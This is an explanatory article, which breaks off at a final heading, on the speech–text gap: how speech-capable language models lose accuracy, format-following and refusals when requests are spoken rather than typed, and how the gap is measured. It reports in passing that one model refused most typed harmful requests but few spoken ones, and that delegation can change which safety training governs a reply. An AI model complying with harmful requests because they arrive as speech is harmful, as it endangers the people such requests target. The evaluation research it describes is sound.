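# The speech–text gap: how AI models reason, follow instructions and refuse when a request is spoken instead of typed

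## What is the speech–text gap, and how do models take in speech?

The speech–text gap is the difference between an AI model's results on a request given as text and on the same request given as speech. Researchers also call it the modality gap, and they count it as positive when the model does better with text. The models are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, many of which now accept speech as well as text.

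Suppose a user types this: "A train leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes two hours and thirty-five minutes. When does it arrive? Reply in one sentence, without digits." The user then reads the same words aloud to the same model. The model might correctly answer a quarter past twelve to one version and wrongly answer a quarter past eleven to the other. Or it might get the time right in both but answer the spoken request with "12:15", breaking the rule against digits. If the request were harmful, such as one for help stealing a neighbour's identity, the model might refuse the typed version and comply with the spoken one, or the reverse. A model can have one of these failures without the others. Yang, Ho and Lee (2025), in *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey of how researchers test such models, treat instruction following as a separate ability because testing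 it helps distinguish a failure to obey from a failure to understand or a lack of knowledge.

### From sound to answer

The simplest design is the cascade, a chain of separate parts. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, a text model answers the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer out if the user wants it spoken. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models like this, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The text model receives only the transcript, so if the transcript is perfect, the typed and spoken versions of the train question are the same input. Any systematic difference in the result must therefore come from the transcript, which might have "nine fourteen" for "nine forty" or lose the line breaks in a list of options. The usual measure of wrong words is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra words in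 a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference text. The recogniser also drops everything that is not a word, such as sarcasm, hesitation or a smoke alarm in the background.

A speech language model takes in audio directly, without transcribing it first. As Cui, Li and colleagues explain in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), the standard practice is to start with a finished text model, called the backbone, and train it further to use sound. An encoder and an adapter sit in front of the backbone.

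The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the encoder in a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Software first cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, 100 per second, and measures the energy of each slice in 128 frequency bands. The encoder, a neural network trained on 40 million hours of audio paired with text, shortens this sequence sixteenfold to 6.25 frames per second, each covering about 160 milliseconds. Each frame is a representation, a list of numbers that encodes a piece of input at a given layer of a model.

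The backbone takes embeddings as input, which are lists of numbers that stand for tokens (words or pieces of words). The adapter, usually a small network, therefore converts these frames into lists of the same length as a text embedding, and it may shorten the sequence of frames again. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, built eight speech language models with a two-layer adapter that compresses the encoder's output by a factor of five. The speech embeddings are then combined with the embeddings of any surrounding text, such as a developer's written instructions, into one sequence, which the backbone processes to generate its answer token by token.

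Even after compression, the spoken and typed forms of a request differ in length. The train question is about 30 tokens as text. Read aloud in ten seconds, it becomes about 60 frames in Qwen3.5-Omni. It would become 250 in the older model that the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes, where each frame covers only 40 milliseconds.

Some models use discrete speech tokens instead. The encoder converts each stretch of sound into one of a fixed set of codes, which the backbone processes much as it processes word tokens. Either way, Cui and colleagues point out, the backbone has to recover both what the speaker said and how they said it from a single stream. Their model, TextPro-SLM, separates the words from the delivery. By default, it passes the backbone a transcript plus one vector that summarises the delivery, which puts it somewhere between a cascade and an ordinary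 speech language model.

Some models produce speech as well as taking it in. In the first of these, the backbone generated only speech tokens. In later ones it generated text as an intermediate step, and many recent models divide the work between a "thinker" and a "talker". In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Thinker is a language model that writes the answer as text, and the Talker is a second network that turns the answer into speech tokens while the Thinker is still writing. The Talker receives both the chosen words and the Thinker's internal representations. The Qwen Team explain that the representations convey a sentence's tone before the sentence is complete, but that the Talker also needs the words to pronounce them correctly, because words that sound nothing alike can have very similar representations.

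Other arrangements exist. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes SpeechGPT, which puts out a sequence of text and then the matching speech, and Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni, which produce text and speech in separate channels with a delay on the speech. Text does seem to help: in the matched models of *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026), generating text alongside speech gave much more coherent output than generating speech alone. (The "modality gap" in that title is a gap in the quality of what a model generates, which is a separate matter from the form of the request.)

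Researchers label each condition by the form of the request and then the form of the reply, as in text-to-text, speech-to-text and speech-to-speech. Speech-to-text here means a spoken question with a written answer, although engineers also use the term for plain transcription.

Most of these systems are half-duplex, meaning they wait for the user to finish before responding. A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. According to *D2* (2026), a half-duplex model processes a complete user turn, while a full-duplex model processes chunks as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds and may speak or stay silent during each. The usual example is Moshi, which Kyutai released in 2024. *RetroThinker* (2026) explains that Moshi runs three parallel streams: the user's audio, the system's own audio, and an "inner monologue" of text that matches the words in the system's speech. At each 80-millisecond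 step, one network takes in all three streams and predicts the next piece of text, and a second network uses the first network's output to predict eight audio tokens. If a user hesitates after "the trip takes", a half-duplex system may respond too early because it treats silence as the end of the turn, whereas a full-duplex model processes the hesitation as a few more chunks of input.

The label is loose, though. According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), the developers of more than a dozen systems have claimed it for substantially different capabilities, and *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a functional property rather than a single architecture. Even a cascade can qualify if its parts run continuously and the user can interrupt; *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) lists this as one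 of three designs. So "full duplex" describes the timing of a conversation and doesn't specify whether the language model received sound or a transcript.

### When to expect a gap

The answer to the train question doesn't depend on the speaker's voice. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, reason that when an answer depends only on linguistic content, the spoken and written versions carry the same information, so the model should reach the same answer from either. Yet all four openly available models they tested did better with text on both sets of questions where only the words matter. Since a model that can answer a question in text has the ability it needs, the loss must therefore come from how it processes the spoken version.

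The answers to other questions depend on sound. "You're leaving" is a statement or a question depending on the pitch at the end, and "great, another meeting" can mean its opposite. Yang and colleagues separate reasoning about spoken content from reasoning about acoustic cues, such as a speaker's traits or the noises in a room. A text version with only the words lacks the evidence needed for acoustic questions. Hsu and colleagues used 2,420 reasoning questions from MMSU, a benchmark in which stress, pauses, emotion or background audio can decide the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 percentage points higher with speech than with text, and MiniCPM-o, another open model, scored 26.9 points higher. Some of that lead came from how the models formatted their answers rather than from the sound. A lead on these questions also doesn't show that a model reasons better about words when it receives them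 as speech.

### The 2024 comparison

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compares the same assistants' scores on typed and spoken requests, and later work such as that of Xiang and colleagues starts from its results. The team took most of the requests from existing datasets, covering general knowledge, format instructions and harmful requests, and turned most of them into audio with Google's speech synthesiser. To make the two versions equivalent, they first had GPT-4o rewrite the text so that it could be spoken, and they left out format instructions that are hard to convey aloud. They marked only written replies, because some of the assistants could not speak.

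Two of the systems were built mainly from Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model from Meta. One, a cascade of the two models, scored 79.06 overall on spoken requests. The other, LLaMA-Omni, is a speech language model in which Whisper's encoder feeds the Llama backbone, and it scored 37.51. LLaMA-Omni was already about seven points behind on typed requests (74.26 against 81.43), so the speech–text gap explains only part of the difference. Still, LLaMA-Omni's score fell by nearly 37 points from text to speech, while the cascade's fell by 2.4.

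The fall affected accuracy, format-following and refusals. LLaMA-Omni's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option questions, went from 79.34 percent to 27.47, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The share of requests in which it obeyed every format instruction went from 45.38 percent to 10.15. Its refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines or redirects without giving harmful detail, went from 98.46 percent to 11.35. The drop in refusals may overstate how often the model complied, because Chen and colleagues detected refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and would have counted a confused reply as compliance. Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, refused 96.73 percent of harmful requests in both forms.

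These scores are out of date, and later models are much stronger than LLaMA-Omni. Even in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio scored 86.42 on spoken requests, within a point of a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o. Hsu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.25 points for Qwen2.5-Omni on SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of a standard knowledge test. A cascade scored 11 points lower on that test than Qwen2.5-Omni did working directly from the audio, so cascades no longer always beat speech language models.

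### Three problems under one name

Strictly, the speech–text gap is how much worse a model does when it receives a request as speech instead of text. Researchers measure it by comparing the same model's written replies to typed requests (text-to-text) and spoken requests (speech-to-text). People also use the term for two other differences between voice and text, and a measurement of one is weak evidence about the others.

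Having to reply aloud in real time adds a separate difficulty. The Qwen Team put the theoretical delay before Qwen3.5-Omni's first sound at 235 milliseconds for the Flash version and 435 for the larger Plus version, with a single user on the system. A model that replies this quickly has almost no time to work through intermediate steps before it starts speaking, whereas a text model can write out pages of reasoning first. Comparing text replies (speech-to-text) with spoken replies (speech-to-speech) to the same spoken requests would isolate this effect.

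Voice products have also often run on weaker models than the text products beside them, and a better encoder would not fix that. In April 2026, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on "a GPT-4o era model". Anthropic's voice mode ran only on Haiku, which the company had picked for its speed, until July 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026) announced the addition of the more capable Sonnet and Opus. Users on the free plan kept Haiku, and Claude Fable is not available in voice, according to Anthropic's help page *Use voice mode*.

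In the same month, OpenAI replaced its old voice mode with GPT-Live, a full-duplex model that sends harder questions to GPT-5.5 in the background while it keeps talking. The newsletter The Batch reported in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* that GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2 percent at its highest reasoning setting on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 45.3 percent for the old voice mode. Both figures are for voice products, so the 39-point rise does not measure a speech–text gap. Much of the rise is presumably due to the use of GPT-5.5.

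Delegation also blurs the distinction between types of system. Developers can pair GPT-Live-1 in their own products with a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The voice model takes in the sound, but a model that works from text handles the hard part of the request, much as in a cascade. Delegation may also affect refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it, so the safety training behind a reply can depend on whether the voice model delegates the spoken request.

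## How is the gap measured?

To measure the gap, researchers pair every spoken question with a typed twin, so that neither condition gets an easier set. Hsu and colleagues define the gap over N questions as

gap = (1/N) × Σ (Tᵢ − Sᵢ)

where Tᵢ is 1 if the model answers question i correctly from text and 0 if it doesn't, and Sᵢ is the same for speech. In other words, the gap is text accuracy minus speech accuracy, in percentage points. The same subtraction works on average marks or refusal rates.

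Some researchers prefer a ratio. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the Modality Recovery Rate as a model's speech score divided by its backbone's text score. At 100 percent, the model does as well with speech as its backbone does with text.

Points lost and the share of the text score kept can rank models differently. Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over two sets of multiple-choice questions from VoiceBench. GPT-4o-mini-Audio scored 78.87 percent with speech, compared with 85.67 for GPT-4o-mini with text. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 71.30 with speech, compared with 77.70 for its backbone with text. GPT-4o-mini-Audio therefore lost more points (6.80 against 6.40) but kept a larger share of the text score (92.06 percent against 91.76). The measures differ only slightly here because the text scores are fairly close. They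 would differ much more for a model that falls from 90 to 80 and one that falls from 40 to 30. Both lose ten points, but the first keeps 89 percent of its text score and the second keeps 75 percent.

Guessing distorts both measures. On four-option questions, a model that ignored the recording and guessed would score about 25 percent. If its backbone scored 80 percent with text, the model would "recover" 31 percent of that score without understanding any of the speech. A weak model can also have a small gap because its text score, say 30 percent, is already close to guessing. A gap or ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the raw scores, which show both problems.

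### Answers that change in both directions

The gap is an average, so it can hide answers that change in opposite directions. Hsu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni 1,000 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, with identical instructions for text and speech. The results were:

| | Right from speech | Wrong from speech |
|---|---|---|
| Right from text | 508 | 233 |
| Wrong from text | 107 | 152 |

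The model answered 74.1 percent of the questions correctly from text and 61.5 percent from speech, a gap of 12.6 points. But it got 340 of the questions (34 percent) right in one form and wrong in the other. On nearly a third of these discordant items, it was right from speech and wrong from text.

McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance between 233 and 107 could be luck. It ignores the 660 questions with the same result in both forms, since they favour neither. If the form of the question made no difference, each discordant item would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and about 170 would land on each. The test statistic is

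(233 − 107)² / (233 + 107) = 15,876 / 340 ≈ 46.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, and a value this high about once in 100 billion times. So this model does better with text on questions like these. The same counts give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 16 points for the gap.

Speech may not have caused all 340 changes. Hsu and colleagues also played the model the same recordings 1.2 times faster, with the pitch and words unchanged, and 280 answers switched between right and wrong. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain this. But 151 answers improved and 129 got worse, which gives a McNemar statistic of only 1.7. The model seems unstable on these puzzles, and even a small change to the input flips many answers. This instability probably accounts for much of the 34 percent, and the evidence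 for a gap is the imbalance between answers that improved and answers that got worse when the puzzles were spoken.

The number of discordant items also depends on the test settings. In another run on the same 1,000 questions, with a higher limit on reply length and more lenient scoring, 178 questions were answered correctly only from text and 56 only from speech. The gap was almost the same, at 12.2 points, but there were only 234 discordant items.

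These counts matter most when a gap is small. With 340 discordant items in 1,000, a gap below about 3.6 points would not be statistically significant under McNemar's test. VoiceBench has only 455 questions from OpenBookQA, so if answers flipped at the same rate there, the threshold would rise to about 5.4 points. Cui and colleagues report smaller gaps on that set, 4.2 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 2.0 for Kimi-Audio, another open model. Answers may flip less often on these questions, but the gaps alone don't show whether either is more than noise.

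A related measure, Cohen's kappa, is the level of agreement after correcting for chance, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the table above, text and speech give the same result on 66 percent of questions, while two unrelated systems with those accuracies would match on 55.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.24. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), which uses kappa to compare systems answer by answer, reports values of 0.93 to 0.98 between two cascades that shared a text model but used a strong and a weak recogniser, though on easier classification tasks.

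### Which text score to compare with

There are four common choices for the text score:

- **The same model given text.** This isolates the form of the request, so it matches the strict definition of the gap.
- **The backbone given text.** This also counts any harm (or benefit) from the training that added speech.
- **A cascade.** This shows whether taking in the sound directly works better than transcribing it first.
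- **The developer's best text model.** This is closest to what a user gives up by talking instead of typing, but it mixes in differences in model strength and thinking time. The VERA benchmark uses a baseline of this kind.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of baseline matters. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and a 7-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal before and after TARS, a training method they designed to narrow the gap. The table gives the gap in points against three baselines. A negative number means the score was higher with speech.

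| Model | Speech score | Same model, text | Backbone, text | Cascade with that backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.30 | 4.87 | 6.40 | 4.25 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 63.23 | 15.16 | 16.21 | 10.17 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal with TARS | 79.80 | 4.02 | −0.36 | −6.40 |

After TARS training, the Phi model has a recovery rate of 100.45 percent, but it still does four points better with text than with speech because the training improved its text score too. A gap measured against a backbone can even be negative. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Cui and colleagues found that Kimi-Audio did 14.8 points better with speech than its backbone did with text. The extra training may have improved the model's knowledge or taught it the answer format, so this result is not evidence that hearing a question helps.

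Comparing a model with itself has the opposite flaw, because damage to its text ability makes the gap look smaller. The best evidence comes from eight models that Xiang and colleagues trained. They trained each of four backbones, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama 3, once with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the backbone's weights, and once with LoRA, which freezes them and trains small added matrices. They used 637,283 single-turn exchanges, each with a request in both spoken and typed form and a written reply. The spoken requests were 1,604 hours of synthetic speech. They then tested the models on 4,947 VoiceBench questions.

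They report that the models did 25 percent worse with speech than their backbones did with text, but this is a drop of 25 percentage points, or about 36 percent in relative terms. The average score falls from 69.31 for the backbones with text to 60.52 for the trained models with text, and then to 44.06 for the trained models with speech. They attribute the first drop, of 8.79 points, to training that eroded the models' general abilities, and the second, of 16.46 points, to the speech input.

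The average starting score of 69.31 is exactly the average of the four cascades that Xiang and colleagues built from Whisper and the same backbones. So the backbones were apparently tested on Whisper's transcripts of the spoken questions instead of the original text. If so, the starting score already reflects some recognition errors, and the damage from training is probably a little larger than 8.79 points. The 16.46 points are unaffected because they come from comparing each trained model with itself.

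Xiang and colleagues conclude that the speech input is the main cause of the loss. That holds for the average but not for both training methods:

| Training method | Lost in training | Lost with speech | Final speech score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14.1 | 11.0 | 44.1 |
| LoRA | 3.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |

The two methods produce almost identical speech scores. The fully fine-tuned models appear to have half the gap when each model is compared with its own text scores, but only because their text scores are worse. Someone who only talks to these models would see no benefit on average.

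A cascade is a fair baseline only if it uses the same text model as the speech model it is compared with. Billa compared Ultravox, a speech language model with a Llama backbone, with two cascades on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Ultravox's agreement (kappa) was 0.65 with a cascade that used Qwen2.5 and 0.78 with one that used Ultravox's own backbone. In the matched comparison, accuracy did not differ significantly (McNemar's test, p = 0.29). Some of the apparent difference between Ultravox and the Qwen2.5 cascade therefore came from their text models rather than from how they handled speech.

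Recording conditions can also reverse the comparison. With clean audio, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points better than a Whisper cascade at judging whether film reviews were positive. When Billa added background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini was 5.6 points worse.

### What can distort the result

Even with the right baseline, the typed and spoken versions of a question may differ in ways that have little to do with how the model handles speech.

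Recognition errors make a loss of reasoning look larger than it is, because a model that mishears a name may reason correctly and still give the wrong answer. One control is to give the same model a transcript of the recording. When Hsu and colleagues did this on the 1,000 puzzles, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 74.1 percent from the original text, 71.5 percent from the transcript and 61.5 percent from the audio. Transcription errors therefore accounted for about 2.6 points of the gap, which was not statistically significant, and the other 10 points remained. Another control is to look only at recordings that a recogniser transcribes correctly. In the second run, Whisper correctly transcribed 123 of the 178 questions that the model got right only from text. Unclear audio therefore can't explain most of those failures, although the model may have misheard words that Whisper transcribed correctly.

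Symbols and answer options can get lost when a synthesiser reads a question aloud, which also widens the gap. Cui and colleagues noticed that Whisper became less stable when a recording contained both a question and its options, so they trained it on spoken examples of that kind. Researchers usually leave out awkward questions instead. For VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues dropped the maths and computer science questions from one set and kept only format-following requests of fewer than 50 words. This makes the comparison fairer but limits the result to requests that are easy to say aloud, and the gap on everything people type is probably larger. Hsu and colleagues used a less drastic control, checking whether the options survived, and found that Whisper recovered 98.4 percent of the phrases marking questions and options in a sample from SpeechMMLU.

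Rewriting a question for speech can make it harder or easier. VoiceBench prompts GPT-4o to spell out numbers, dates, abbreviations and symbols. Spelled-out numbers might make a calculation harder, but a rewrite might also clarify a confusing question. If the typed version keeps the original wording, the comparison mixes the effect of the rewrite with the effect of speech. Also giving the model the rewritten question as text separates the two effects.

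Cascades are useful for catching errors in a comparison because they shouldn't score higher on speech than on text. A transcript shouldn't contain anything useful that the original text lacks. Yet Chen and colleagues report that their cascade of Whisper and Llama scored 81.54 percent on spoken OpenBookQA questions and only 72.53 on typed ones. Wang and colleagues give 72.53 for the same cascade on spoken questions and 80.88 for Llama on typed ones, so Chen and colleagues' table probably has its two figures swapped.

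Synthetic voices usually make the gap look smaller than it would be for real users. Yang and colleagues report that researchers typically build spoken reasoning tests by running existing text questions through a synthesiser. Chen and colleagues compared questions people had recorded on their own devices with synthetic versions of the same questions. All six systems scored higher with the synthetic voice. The difference was negligible for Qwen2-Audio (3.43 out of 5 with real recordings against 3.46 with the synthetic voice) but large for VITA, another open model (2.15 against 3.21).

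The choice of synthetic voice also affects scores. On another set of questions, the six systems averaged 4.22 with text and between 3.45 and 3.78 with speech, depending on the voice. The top and bottom places in the ranking stayed the same across voices, but LLaMA-Omni came second with both Google voices and fourth with one from MeloTTS. Chen and colleagues' description of the ranking as consistent is therefore only partly right. Testing with several voices shows how much a result depends on the synthesiser, but recordings of real people are needed to show how well it applies to human speech.

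When a model replies aloud, many tests transcribe the reply and score the transcript. Any recognition error then counts against the model, which makes speech look worse. URO-Bench scores replies this way, and Xiang and colleagues point out that it may therefore favour cascades. Transcription can also make speech look better if the recogniser correctly guesses a slurred word that a listener would miss. Scoring only written replies, as VoiceBench does, avoids the problem. To check the scoring of spoken replies, a tester could synthesise known correct answers in the same voice and count how many are marked wrong.

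Judges can also rate a reply differently when they read a transcript than when they hear the audio. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people's preferences depend less on length when they hear replies than when they read them. Spoken replies are often short, so a judge who reads transcripts and favours longer answers would rate speech lower than a listener would. Having judges listen to the audio controls for this.

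Differences in the length of written replies can also distort the gap. When Wang and colleagues asked the Phi model to reason step by step, its speech score rose from 63.16 to 70.06, while its text score rose only from 78.10 to 78.50. The gap fell from 14.9 points to 8.4. One plausible explanation is that the model had been writing out less of its reasoning after hearing a question than after reading one. A limit on reply length can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which replies are longer. Cui and colleagues set a limit of 512 tokens for a maths test in which Qwen2.5-Omni scored 19.7 points below its backbone, so part of that loss may come from replies that were cut off before the working was finished. To control for this, testers can give the same instructions in both conditions, set a generous limit and report how long the replies were.

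Finally, the scoring software may fail to find the answer in a reply and mark the reply wrong. In one run of 300 puzzles, MiniCPM-o scored 56.7 percent with speech and 50.0 with text, a gap of −6.7 points. But Hsu and colleagues' software could not read 98 of the text answers, compared with 51 of the speech answers. Among the answers it could read, accuracy was about 74 percent with text and 68 with speech, a gap of about +6 points. These two accuracies aren't fully comparable, because the unreadable answers were to different questions in each condition. Wang and colleagues address the problem with a separate model, xFinder, which extracts the chosen option from each reply.

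## How much accuracy is lost when a question is spoken?

Qwen2.5-Omni loses about three points of accuracy on general-knowledge questions when they are spoken instead of typed, and nearly forty on one kind of logic puzzle. Both figures come from a study of four open models by Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), first released as *Anatomy of the Modality Gap* and later revised as *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*. The study compares each model's accuracy on spoken and typed questions, and all the answers are written.

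On SpeechMMLU, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 73.49 percent with text and 70.24 percent with speech. On the 1,000 BIG-Bench Hard puzzles, it scored 72.7 percent with text and 59.9 percent with speech. The second loss is worse than it looks, because each puzzle has only two possible answers. According to *Is Text All You Need?* (2026), always giving the most frequent answer for each type of puzzle would score 53.7 percent. The text score is 19 points above that baseline and the speech score only 6, so the model loses about two-thirds of its advantage over the baseline when the puzzles are spoken. On SpeechMMLU, where guessing would score 25 percent, the same calculation gives a loss of about 7 percent.

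Hsu and colleagues also gave the same model a Whisper transcript in place of the audio. On the puzzles, this cascade scored 67.4, recovering more than half of the loss. On SpeechMMLU it scored 59.23, well below the model's score from audio. In a sample of 200 SpeechMMLU recordings, Whisper got about 3 percent of the words wrong, which seems too few to explain the 14-point drop from the original text. A difference in the prompt or in the format of the model's answers may be responsible, so this is weak evidence that audio beats a transcript for knowledge questions.

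The other three models did worse. A rerun on 300 questions from each test gives results for all four:

| Model | SpeechMMLU, text | SpeechMMLU, speech | Puzzles, text | Puzzles, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 72.3 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| MiniCPM-o | 57.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 55.3 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 49.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 67.0 | 16.3 | 57.3 | 29.3 |

MiniCPM-o's apparent lead on spoken puzzles comes mostly from the unreadable text answers described earlier. Qwen2-Audio's lead has the same cause. Of its 300 text answers, 81 were unreadable, and among its readable answers, 58 percent were right with text and 54 percent with speech. For LLaMA-Omni, 114 of the 300 spoken answers on each test were unreadable and the rest were right about as often as guesses would be, so "reasoning loss" is the wrong description of its results.

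The size of the gap also varies between runs. In the first version of the study, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 6.7 points on SpeechMMLU and only 3.9 on the puzzles, so speech seemed to hurt accuracy more on knowledge questions. In four later runs on the puzzles, including one from the follow-up study described below, the gap was between 7 and 13 points. The speech score hardly changed in those runs (59.7 to 61.5), while the text score ranged from 67.0 to 74.1. Much of the variation in the gap therefore comes from the text score, which probably depends on how much the instructions and the reply limit encourage the model to work through the problem.

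### Puzzles about who is lying

The 1,000 puzzles come in four types of 250 each. In "Hyperbaton", the model must choose which of two phrases has its adjectives in the natural order. In "Navigate", it must work out whether a list of movements leads back to the start. In "Sports understanding", it must decide whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In "Web of lies", it is given a chain of people who vouch for or accuse one another, and must work out whether the last one is truthful.

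Here is one of the chains, with the reasoning beside each statement:

| Statement | What follows |
|---|---|
| Jamey tells the truth. | This is given. |
| Raymond says Jamey lies. | That is false, so Raymond is lying. |
| Audrie says Raymond lies. | That is true, so Audrie is truthful. |
| Michaela says Audrie lies. | That is false, so Michaela is lying. |
| Rashida says Michaela lies. | That is true, so Rashida is truthful. |

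The question is whether Rashida tells the truth, and the correct answer is yes. Each step is easy, but a mistake in any one of them reverses the answer. In one run, Qwen2.5-Omni answered yes to the typed version and no to the spoken one. It switched to yes when Hsu and colleagues played the same recording 1.2 times faster, and with different instructions it got both versions right. Because the model's answer can change this easily, the result from a single puzzle is weak evidence.

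Over all 250 chains, though, accuracy fell from 89.6 percent with text to 52.0 percent with speech, about what a coin toss would give. Accuracy on the navigation puzzles did not change. In that run, the model got 122 fewer puzzles right with speech than with text, and 94 of those were lying puzzles. The gap on the other three types together was under four percentage points.

Misheard names may be one reason accuracy drops on the lying puzzles, which are full of uncommon names. Whisper got nearly 10 percent of the words wrong in a sample of these puzzles, compared with about 3 percent for the other types. A model that interprets the same name as "Audrie" in one sentence and "Audrey" in the next may treat it as two people.

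### Losing track of who said what

A follow-up study examined this failure directly. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal on the same four types of puzzle, with a limit of 256 tokens per reply. These are the percentages correct:

| Puzzle type | Qwen, text | Qwen, speech | Phi, text | Phi, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
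| Adjective order | 72.0 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 56.4 |
| Navigation | 52.8 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| Sports | 56.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 48.0 |
| Who is lying | 86.8 | 52.8 | 91.6 | 50.8 |

Without the lying puzzles, Qwen did 1.9 points better with speech than with text, and Phi did 3.9 points worse. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about speech but fail at "entity binding", or matching each person to the right claim. They suspect that the encoder blurs the boundaries between words when it compresses the audio, but they did not vary the encoder to test this.

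To test the diagnosis, they wrote a prompt that makes the model do the binding in writing: list the people mentioned, write down what each one claims, resolve the claims in order, and then give the answer. The model produces the list itself from the audio and gets up to 1,024 tokens. Accuracy on the spoken lying puzzles rose from 52.8 to 69.2 percent for Qwen and from 50.8 to 75.2 percent for Phi. Raising the token limit without changing the instructions moved the speech scores by at most 0.2 points, so the extra space does not explain the gains.

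One example shows how the prompt helps. On a question about a chain of five people who all vouch for one another, Qwen first answered only "No". With the new prompt, it misheard Ka as "Cass" and Inga as "Ignatia", but still reached the right answer because it used each wrong name consistently.

Another experiment supports this conclusion. When the team replaced every name in the typed puzzles with a random string, Qwen's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, from 89.6 to 86.0, so strange names alone can't explain a 34-point loss. But if each person kept the same string throughout a puzzle, the experiment didn't test the more damaging error of hearing one name in two different ways.

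The prompt recovered about half of the original loss for Qwen and 60 percent for Phi. With the same prompt, Qwen scored 95.6 percent on the typed puzzles and Phi scored 87.2, so gaps of 26 and 12 points remained between typed and spoken versions. Hsu and colleagues describe this as recovery to near the text level, which is generous given those gaps. The prompt also roughly triples the number of tokens the model generates, which is a problem for an assistant that has to answer quickly.

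It is less clear that the prompt worked by repairing binding. Phi reasoned step by step on the typed puzzles, but nearly all its replies to the spoken ones gave only an answer, and 97 percent were under 30 characters. Its drop from 91.6 on typed puzzles to 50.8 on spoken ones is therefore also a drop from answers with written reasoning to answers mostly without it. Any prompt that got Phi to write out its reasoning might have helped.

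For Qwen, there is some evidence that the list of people matters. Adding "Let us think step by step" raised its score by only 2.4 points. In a separate run, Hsu and colleagues tested the parts of the prompt one at a time:

| Instruction | Accuracy on spoken lying puzzles |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 51.6 |
| Give the answer in a set format | 55.6 |
| Set format, and reason step by step | 59.2 |
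| Set format, and list the people | 62.0 |
| Full prompt | 69.2 |

They credit the list with 59 percent of the full effect, but this includes the four points that came from the set format. Without those, the list's share is 36 percent. The list also beat step-by-step reasoning by only seven puzzles out of 250, which could easily be chance. The combination clearly works better than either part, but the experiment doesn't show that listing people is the main reason.

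### When speech scores higher than text

The gap reverses on MMSU, where the answer can depend on the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher. (VoiceBench has a different set with the same name, made from written knowledge questions.) Hsu and colleagues found a similar reversal in the entity-binding study, where Phi scored 71.9 percent with speech and 47.5 percent with text.

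Part of speech's lead is expected, because the text leaves out cues such as tone of voice. Answer formatting also contributed, at least for Qwen. The scoring software could not read 257 of its 2,420 text answers, compared with one of its speech answers. Even if all 257 had been correct, the text score would have risen by only 10.6 points, leaving speech ahead by nearly 24. MiniCPM-o had four unreadable text answers and one unreadable speech answer, so formatting explains almost none of its lead.

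There may also be a simpler reason. Speech had some of its largest leads on tasks that depend mainly on words. When asked to choose how a passage continues, both models scored 99 percent or more with speech but 22.7 percent with text, about what guessing among four options would give. A transcript should be enough for that task, so the low text scores suggest that the text prompt contained the question and the options but not what the speaker said. If so, much of the reversal comes from text prompts that lacked the material needed to answer.

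Either way, the lead doesn't offset the losses on the logic puzzles, where both versions contain everything the model needs. As expected, the entity-binding prompt did not improve results on MMSU.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

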